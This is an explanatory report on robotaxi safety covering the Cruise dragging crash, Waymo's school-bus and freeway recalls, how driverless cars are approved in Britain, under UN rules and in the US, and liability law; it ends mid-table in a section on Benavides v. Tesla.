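Many people want driverless cars on the road soon, even though they accept that the evidence on deaths is incomplete. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study by Kalra and David Groves, modelled the effects of introducing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver and of waiting until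 they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in most scenarios, partly because the cars improved faster once they were in use.

The argument holds only if the cars are already somewhat safer. More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving, being 10% safer than human drivers would save about 400 lives a year, and being 10% more dangerous would cause about 400 more deaths. Waymo's injury record makes it much more likely that its own cars would save lives, but it isn't evidence that a competitor's cars are safe.

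Zipper objects that people will travel more by car because robotaxis are comfortable and private, so deaths could rise even if each mile becomes safer. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its benefit. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, each human-driven mile it replaced would have to become more than five robotaxi miles before injury crashes increased. Nobody yet knows the equivalent figure for deaths.

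By expanding a fleet gradually, an authority can avoid much of the choice between waiting for proof of safety and gambling without it. A fleet of Waymo's present size would be in only four or five fatal crashes a year even if it were no safer than human drivers, and its injury record would show a general decline in safety long before that many had happened. The authority could allow more cars, faster roads or snow one step at a time, and require enough miles at each step to check the injury rate. But it would need to know how many miles the cars had driven. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

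## Robotaxis in rare situations: the Cruise dragging crash and Waymo's school-bus recall

A fleet's crash rate measures how safely it drives on average, but not how it behaves in a particular rare situation. Engineers could have listed most rare situations in advance, but a few are novel, meaning nobody foresaw them and nothing in training resembled them. A car may fail in a foreseeable situation because its developers gave it too little practice, or it may fail even though they had prepared it. An authority can demand evidence about any listed situation, but it can only ask for general caution in situations nobody has thought of.

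### The Cruise crash, second by second

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two firms' timelines and criticised the car's design.

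At 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. The light turned green, and a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction against her signal. The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the robotaxi's lane | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves that lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
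| −4.7 | She stops because oncoming traffic blocks her way | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
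| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi used a neural network to predict where the Nissan and the pedestrian would go. About 4.8 seconds before the impact, its predictions were consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi kept accelerating. After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software repeatedly lost track of her. The robotaxi finally braked because something occupied the space ahead, rather than because it had identified a person.

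Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It also doubted that the robotaxi could have avoided her even by reacting to the Nissan's collision. Koopman thinks it could have stopped in time, and a simple calculation supports him. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from where it later hit her. At 17.6 mph, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in about 6 metres. Even after a one-second delay, the robotaxi would have stopped with about 9 metres to spare.

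### How the pull-over caused the dragging

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car in place or moved it out of traffic. Engineers call the intended stopped state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the definition requires only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. Pulling over is often sensible because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. Cruise had also already faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that blocked streets.

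This time, two errors combined:

1. The software used the last known positions of nearby objects to work out which side of the car had been hit. The car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, which could see only a raised leg bent towards the next lane.
2. The software therefore classified the impact as a side collision, which called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.
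3. The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the position and drove on.

The car stopped after 20 feet only because the pedestrian's body caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her legs throughout.

A fallback in runtime assurance is safe only if the system correctly judges its own situation, which the Cruise car failed to do. Cruise could have added a check by having the car wait for a person. Remote workers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that after hitting something, the car should have stayed still until they had assessed the scene.

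It is not publicly known whether the part of the system that misclassified the collision used machine learning. Exponent describes the prediction model as a deep-learning model, but Cruise redacted much of the section on collision detection. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event. A person thrown from one car into the path of another may be close to novel, but a person lying under a car is a foreseeable result of any pedestrian collision, and that was when the pull-over did its harm. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles, so they could easily have had no such crash. A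 fleet with the same fault that drove Waymo's 271 million miles would be expected to have between 3 and 27 such crashes.

### What Cruise told the regulators

When Cruise met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's representatives tried to play a full video and waited for questions, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the meetings with NHTSA and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. California DMV (2023) states in its suspension order that the video it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Up to that stop, the video showed only a car braking hard for someone thrown in front of it.

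Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead anyone. But the firm interviewed no regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors, as Smith (2024) notes. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists both unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars everywhere and recalled the software on all 950. Koopman thinks the poor disclosure, rather than the crash, was arguably the main reason for the shutdown. Cruise had ceased operating by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which ended in a collision. In all five the car had tried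 to avoid the person, so data on avoidance alone would have shown little about what the cars did after a collision.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

A school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm is neither novel nor particularly rare. Drivers have to stop and wait while children get on or off.

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo illegally passing a school bus (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025) put the district's request to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf in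 *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo refused. It believed its latest software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its software already had a feature that kept cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

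The cars could recognise a school bus and stop for it, but a second goal overrode the first. The situation was understood, yet the software mishandled it because of an update to a more general part of the system. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method or the obstruction feature was a neural network, or whether the predictions were wrong. The form's separate field for the cause is blank.

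Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, identified the behaviour in October and installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its safety board decided on a recall, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which needed no further work because they already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

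### Violations after the fix

The violations continued. By 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation, Austin had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January, when an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

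In this case the software fix may have worked as intended, since the car stayed still until a person gave it wrong information. But Waymo had made the car's behaviour depend on that information, so the person's error is still a failure of the system that an authority would have to assess.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate. NHTSA says most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency has not yet determined what caused them.

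This shows that the fix did not end the violations, but it may still have made them less frequent. Waymo finished installing it only eight weeks after the first known violation, while the period after installation lasted almost a year, with a growing fleet. By a rough estimate, Waymo drove ten times as far in the later period. Even if violations per mile had fallen by 80%, the total would have been twice as high after the fix as before it. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped school buses the cars met in each period, especially because they would meet fewer during school holidays.

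### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis because they might drive into closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

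The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide.

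Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned junctions where someone directs traffic by hand, because cars had failed to stay stopped for police signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already installed an update for the police signals but was still developing one for the closed lanes.

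Roadworks and police officers directing traffic are foreseeable, so any list of test conditions should include them. The cars may have had too little training on these situations, or they may have recognised the closure or the officer's signal and still chosen the wrong action. The public accounts describe what the cars did but not which component failed, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. From June, however, lack of warning was no longer an excuse for errors involving closed lanes.

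### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The company later said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation first, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Some cars blocked the road while they waited, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

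The cars could handle a single dark traffic signal, but Waymo had not prepared its confirmation system for a citywide power cut, which was rare but foreseeable. Suppose remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 160 (invented figures). After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front of the queue. Tests of one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively, which would reduce the workers' load but also remove some human checks.

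### Why the average hardly changes

Waymo's injury rate can stay low despite its repeated school-bus violations, because the rate depends on how often each kind of situation arises and how often it ends in injury. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 50,000 miles, and one illegal pass in 10,000 injures somebody. If the car passed every bus illegally, it would cause one such injury per 500 million miles, or 0.002 per million. That would add only 0.3% to Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

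There is a good argument for disregarding such a small effect when deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, especially since human drivers break the same law. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January were not Waymo's. The argument is weaker when deciding whether to approve robotaxis without conditions, because the risk falls on children who have no choice about it, and the injury figure in the example is invented because nobody has enough data to measure the real one. The fault is also easier to fix than the habits of thousands of separate drivers because the cars share their software, so an authority has good reason to insist on a fix before anyone is hurt.

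### What a fix does and does not guarantee

Waymo's school-bus remedy stops the software from prioritizing traffic flow over staying stopped for a bus. Engineers can check such a priority directly if they have written it as a rule. But the rule helps only when the system has correctly determined that a school bus has its signals on, the step that failed on 12 January.

Retraining a network gives a weaker guarantee. All its responses depend on the same weights, so changing them to correct one situation can alter its behaviour in others. The August release shows that updating one part of a driving system can have the same effect, whether or not that part was learned. Developers can reduce the risk by recording every known failure and rerunning all the recordings on each new release, which protects against the return of those failures but not against new ones.

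Cruise said that with its update the car would have stayed still on 2 October. Replaying the crash can confirm this, but it can't show what the car would do if the pedestrian lay at a different angle or under the rear axle. Road testing could hardly settle that, because a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without such an event to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 100 million miles. Cruise therefore relied on extensive simulation, which covers only the variations that engineers include. Behavior around school buses is much easier to test. About 3,000 encounters without a violation would show, with the same confidence, that a car illegally passes fewer than one bus in 1,000, provided the encounters are representative.

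Waymo's interim remedy for closed freeway lanes gives the firmest guarantee because it keeps the cars off freeways. This shrinks the operational design domain, so the guarantee lasts only until Waymo allows freeway driving again.

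## How driverless cars are approved in Britain, under UN rules and in the United States

American regulators dealt with the faults in Cruise's and Waymo's software after the cars had begun carrying passengers, because federal law does not require anyone to approve driving software in advance. Britain and the United Nations have written rules that require such approval. This section compares the three systems by following an imagined robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Its maker wants to run it in the centre of one city, at up to 40 mph, in any weather except snow. A frozen neural network does most of the driving.

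### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the robotaxi goes through three stages, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). It first needs type approval, which checks that it meets technical and environmental standards. It then needs authorisation, which depends on whether it can drive safely and legally without a driver. After that, it remains regulated for as long as it is in use.

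To be authorised, the car must pass the Act's "self-driving test". It must drive acceptably safely, and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, without anyone watching it in case they need to intervene. The transport secretary judges this with the help of a statement of safety principles. According to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes*, these principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

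That is a higher standard than the one in Waymo's crash comparison, which uses the average driver. Suppose drunk, speeding and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and have 40% of the injury crashes (invented figures). Everyone else then has 60% of the crashes over 90% of the miles, a rate one third below average. A robotaxi 20% safer than the average driver would still be more dangerous than a careful driver. The condition about traffic law also matters, because a car can repeatedly pass school buses illegally and hardly change its injury rate.

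The standard is harder to apply to a fleet than to a person. British courts already compare a driver accused of careless or dangerous driving with a competent and careful one, and can ask whether such a driver would have braked sooner at a particular crossing. But nobody publishes a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so an authority can't look up the rate a robotaxi fleet has to beat.

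The Act also makes a company responsible for how the car drives. This "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer, must ensure that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. A licensed operator must also oversee the journeys, since nobody on board can take over. The government can fine these companies and change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It is a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, which would matter in a case like Cruise's.

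Most of this system is not yet in operation. The part of the Act on permits for passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, so the robotaxi's operator can already apply for a permit (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026). The government was consulting on the safety principles in June, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement. The law firm CMS expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

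### The UN rules and when they take effect

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree technical rules for vehicles, voted for two texts on automated driving (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The texts have similar content but different legal effects.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including Britain and the EU countries, recognise each other's approvals. It is not in force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end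 of January 2027.

The June vote established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, but each country still decides how much of the regulation to put into its own law. A country that decides not to adopt it only has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The American delegation voted in favour, but the law firm Sidley predicted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

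Under Regulation 185, the robotaxi's maker would apply to one country's approval authority. Sidley's account of the draft global text shows what the authority would examine:

1. The maker's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards and dealing with them from development until the cars leave service. Auditors check it periodically.
2. The maker's description of the car's operational design domain.
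3. A safety case arguing that the car poses no unreasonable risk in that domain.
4. Results from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The maker has to show that its simulations are credible, and the authority can demand demonstrations or further tests.
5. Arrangements for monitoring the cars in service, recording data and reporting safety-relevant events.

Under the rules, the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but there is no permitted crash rate. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

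This is sensible because developers can train a network for any fixed test, as the robot policies trained on varied camera positions showed, and a pass is then weaker evidence of how the network will behave in other conditions. The drawback is that two authorities could reach opposite verdicts on the same robotaxi, and other members would normally have to recognise the more lenient one's approval. In Britain the car would still need authorisation before it could drive itself.

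The rules also have gaps that their drafters are still working on. A British paper from September 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements that have no matching instructions for assessing them. In October, Japan asked for a review of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. It was concerned that nobody can see how such a model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may not find the cause of a crash. Japan plans to identify the problems first and consider amendments later, so the imagined robotaxi could be approved before there are any special requirements for its network.

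### A safety case for one claim

Because there is no pass mark, approval depends heavily on the safety case. A full safety case for a robotaxi has many claims, each supported by smaller ones. The example below uses a single claim, with invented figures, to show how the parts fit together.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In its operating area, the robotaxi fails to yield to a pedestrian with right of way less than once in 100,000 encounters |
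| Argument | The test encounters resemble those in service, the car's log records all of them, and enough of them passed without a failure to support the rate |
| Evidence | 300,000 logged encounters on the city's streets, with no failure to yield |
| Doubt | The log contains only pedestrians that the car detected |

A record of 300,000 encounters without a failure does support a failure rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. But the log counts an encounter only when the network detects the pedestrian. If the network overlooks a man in a dark coat and the car drives on, the log records no failure, however many times this happens.

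To deal with the doubt, the maker could have people watch a random sample of the raw video. If they found 10,000 pedestrians with right of way and the car had missed five of them, that would be one in 2,000, fifty times the claimed rate. The car may have stopped for some of the five anyway, perhaps because of a red light, but the log would no longer support the claim. The maker would then have to improve the network, find better evidence or claim less. For example, if all five were in the dark, it could ask for approval to drive only in daylight.

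UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for safety cases of this kind, first published in 2020, with Koopman as its principal author. It gives the maker long lists of topics the case has to cover, including sensor faults, training data, maintenance and what happens to passengers when there is no driver to help them. The maker can leave out some items, but only if it explains why they don't apply. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or a permitted crash rate. Someone independent of the development team has to assess the safety case.

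UL 4600 also requires measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are on the road. For the pedestrian claim, the maker might track how often the car first detects someone less than two seconds before it would reach them. An increase would cast doubt on the claim before anyone was hurt.

Such indicators are useful only if they correlate with real danger. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research that tested several on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead did best, with a score of 0.883, which means it rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That may be accurate enough to show that a fleet is getting worse, but using it to predict individual crashes would produce far too many false alarms.

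### When the maker argues its own case

The company that writes a safety case wants to sell the product, and it chooses which evidence to present. The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the recently completed case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, since the type had flown for more than 30 years.

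Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a general version of this criticism in 2011. She argued that people told to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and discount the rest, so they should try to show that it is unsafe. AI raises a further difficulty because, as Lee and colleagues note, traditional safety cases assume stable designs and known ways of failing, while developers discover much of what an AI system does only after training it.

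Defenders of safety cases can answer that every approval involves some argument from evidence to safety, and that writing it down gives critics something to attack. Critics can easily question the pedestrian log once the maker has stated that it records every encounter. That assumption would be much harder to spot in a folder of test reports. This defence is fair, but it works only if a competent critic reads the case and has some power to reject it.

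Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check whether a case is complete and its evidence authentic. A registry would keep the validated versions so that overseers could compare systems and trace changes. But the Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to read the reports it was supposed to check. The safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby would instead have the people writing a case record, in the case itself, every serious doubt and how they resolved it.

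These remedies all depend on the maker handing over what it knows. The power under the UN rules to demand extra tests helps, as does Britain's offence of withholding safety information. An authority could also choose some of the raw video itself rather than rely on the maker's selection, which would be an easy and effective way to check the pedestrian claim.

### The American route and the Zoox exemption

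In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts. No federal standard covers how well software drives. If the robotaxi had a steering wheel and pedals and met the existing standards, its maker would need no federal approval for the network. NHTSA could investigate the robotaxi later and seek a recall if it found a safety defect.

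The states grant permission to operate, and their rules differ widely. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles, which stopped Cruise, issues the permit a maker needs for driverless operation. The maker needs another permit from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

The imagined robotaxi has no steering wheel, so it doesn't meet the federal standards and needs an exemption. In July 2026, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox won the first exemption for paid robotaxis without human controls. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reports that Zoox, which had 105 vehicles at the time, may deploy up to 2,500 in each of the next two years, subject to state and local approval. The total of 5,000 would exceed Waymo's November fleet.

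The exemption waives parts of eight standards, including those for rear visibility, brakes and glazing. NHTSA's notice justifies this legally on the ground that the requirements would prevent a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one from reaching the market. But this comparison mainly concerns equipment. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that Zoox's systems exceed what the standards require, and added that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately".

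NHTSA made the same distinction in June, when it proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in cars that no human will drive. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that these cars must still stop within the required distance, but that the agency treats whether they brake at the right moment as a separate question.

The conditions on Zoox's exemption, however, do cover how its cars drive. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures. Zoox has to report crashes and inappropriate stops and publish maps of where its cars operate, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption. This is close to the step-by-step expansion that would let an authority learn from a fleet's injury record. NHTSA has this control because the car lacks a steering wheel, so it would not have the same control over a maker that put the same network into a conventional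 car.

Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that there was "no data behind the promises" in Zoox's application (ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). The conditions only partly address his objection, because they will produce data from now on, while a maker under Regulation 185 would have to present its evidence before approval. Zoox had just recalled all 105 cars over software that might not detect heavy smoke, so the need for caution was already clear.

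The federal government has not filled the gap since. In June, NHTSA withdrew the previous administration's proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme for automated vehicles. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary scheme too weak. The agency is now collecting comments on new guidance, which may cover safety cases. That guidance will also be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027. Morrison expects the first federal safety standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration.

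Congress could move faster with the SELF DRIVE Act, which would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles and let makers leave out manual controls. A separate transportation bill would set federal requirements for driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles. It was still in dispute in mid-November, when campaigners urged Democrats to abandon it (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026).

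### What happens when the software changes

Suppose the robotaxi brakes late for people in wheelchairs, and the maker retrains its network to correct this. The sensors, the streets and the purpose stay the same, but many of the weights change.

| Regime | Before the new version goes out | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The company must make sure the car still passes the self-driving test; detailed rules are due with the rest of the scheme | The government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
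| UN rules | The maker assesses the update through an audited process and returns to the authority if it affects what the authority approved | The maker monitors the cars and reports safety-relevant events |
| United States | The maker decides | NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall |

The American approach lets companies update their software quickly, which helps when an update fixes a danger. It also let Waymo release, without any federal authority checking it first, the August 2025 software that made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

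Deciding which updates affect the approval is difficult under the UN approach, because retraining a network to correct one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere. If the authority had to re-approve every new set of weights, the people in wheelchairs would wait months for the correction, but without any re-approval its finding would soon be out of date. In October, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and changes, which would avoid re-approving model updates. But the FAA's objection to relying on process alone also applies to this proposal.

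American medical regulation offers a compromise. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. The maker can later release a changed model without a new application if the change is in the plan and the model passes the tests. Any other significant change needs a fresh review.

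For the robotaxi, a plan might allow retraining on new pictures of pedestrians, provided the cameras and the part of the city stayed the same. Before going on the road, each version would have to detect at least 99.9% of the pedestrians in a test set and do no worse than its predecessor at detecting children, wheelchair users or people in the dark. Driving in snow or on motorways would require a new approval.

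The tests in such a plan can become less reliable with repeated use. If each version that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developers try 20 such versions independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The plan therefore needs fresh test data or a limit on the number of attempts. Even then, it covers only the failures that the tests look for. For a car, a good plan would also require the maker to retest each version on all known failures and release it to a few vehicles first.

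### Learned safety components in EU machinery

Beyond road vehicles, the EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 to products such as factory robots. Makers of most machinery will still be able to declare for themselves that it meets the rules. But an independent body designated by a government will have to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour". An example might be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes too close.

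The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen model counts. Self-evolving control systems must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, must let people correct the machine at any time, and must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in products that already need independent assessment, such as lifts and many medical devices. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. They also agreed to handle AI in machinery through the machinery rules, so that makers would not face overlapping requirements.

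Cars and aircraft come under the AI Act only indirectly. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for cars and aircraft, so the robotaxi's maker would meet those requirements, if at all, as part of vehicle approval. The Act also has a version of the FDA's change plan. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider described at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

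## Who pays after a crash: Benavides v. Tesla and the new European liability rules

Approval rules aim to prevent crashes, but some will still happen. Courts usually use negligence or product liability law to decide who pays for the harm. Both work best when an expert can take the machine apart and find the fault, such as a cracked brake line.

### What counts as a defect in a learned controller

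In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula in 1947. It is careless to leave out a precaution if

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss from that accident. Suppose a second pedestrian detector would cost a maker $20 million for its whole fleet and have a 40% chance of preventing a crash costing $100 million. The expected loss is $40 million, so the maker should have fitted it. For a learned controller, P is the hardest number to estimate, especially in untested conditions.

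In a product liability claim, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from its design, from design defects and inadequate warnings. Every car in a fleet runs the same fixed model, so a network that overlooks a pedestrian is usually working as built, and the dispute is about its design.

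Florida uses two tests for a design defect, according to Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025). Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits claims about a learned controller, because a claimant can argue that people expect a car to notice pedestrians without having to explain how the network works. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A claimant could propose a retrained network, but would have to show that it would have detected the pedestrian in the crash without missing others. A change outside the network, such as a lower speed limit or a better check on the driver, is much easier to propose.

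### The crash on Card Sound Road

The plaintiffs in Benavides v. Tesla took this easier route. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. About a minute before the crash, the display showed a warning that the car would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

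McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. A driver watching the road could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at the car's speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or use its emergency brakes.

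Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, not a certified driverless one. It was Level 2 on the car industry's scale of automation, which means the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The case therefore shows little about how a court would treat a robotaxi, whose passengers have no such duty. It also doesn't settle who pays when a network fails to recognise something, because this car had detected the obstacles.

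### Each side's case

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, as Fortune (2025) reported. The plaintiffs could still argue that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. They could also ask for punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. They alleged three design defects:

| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
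|---|---|---|
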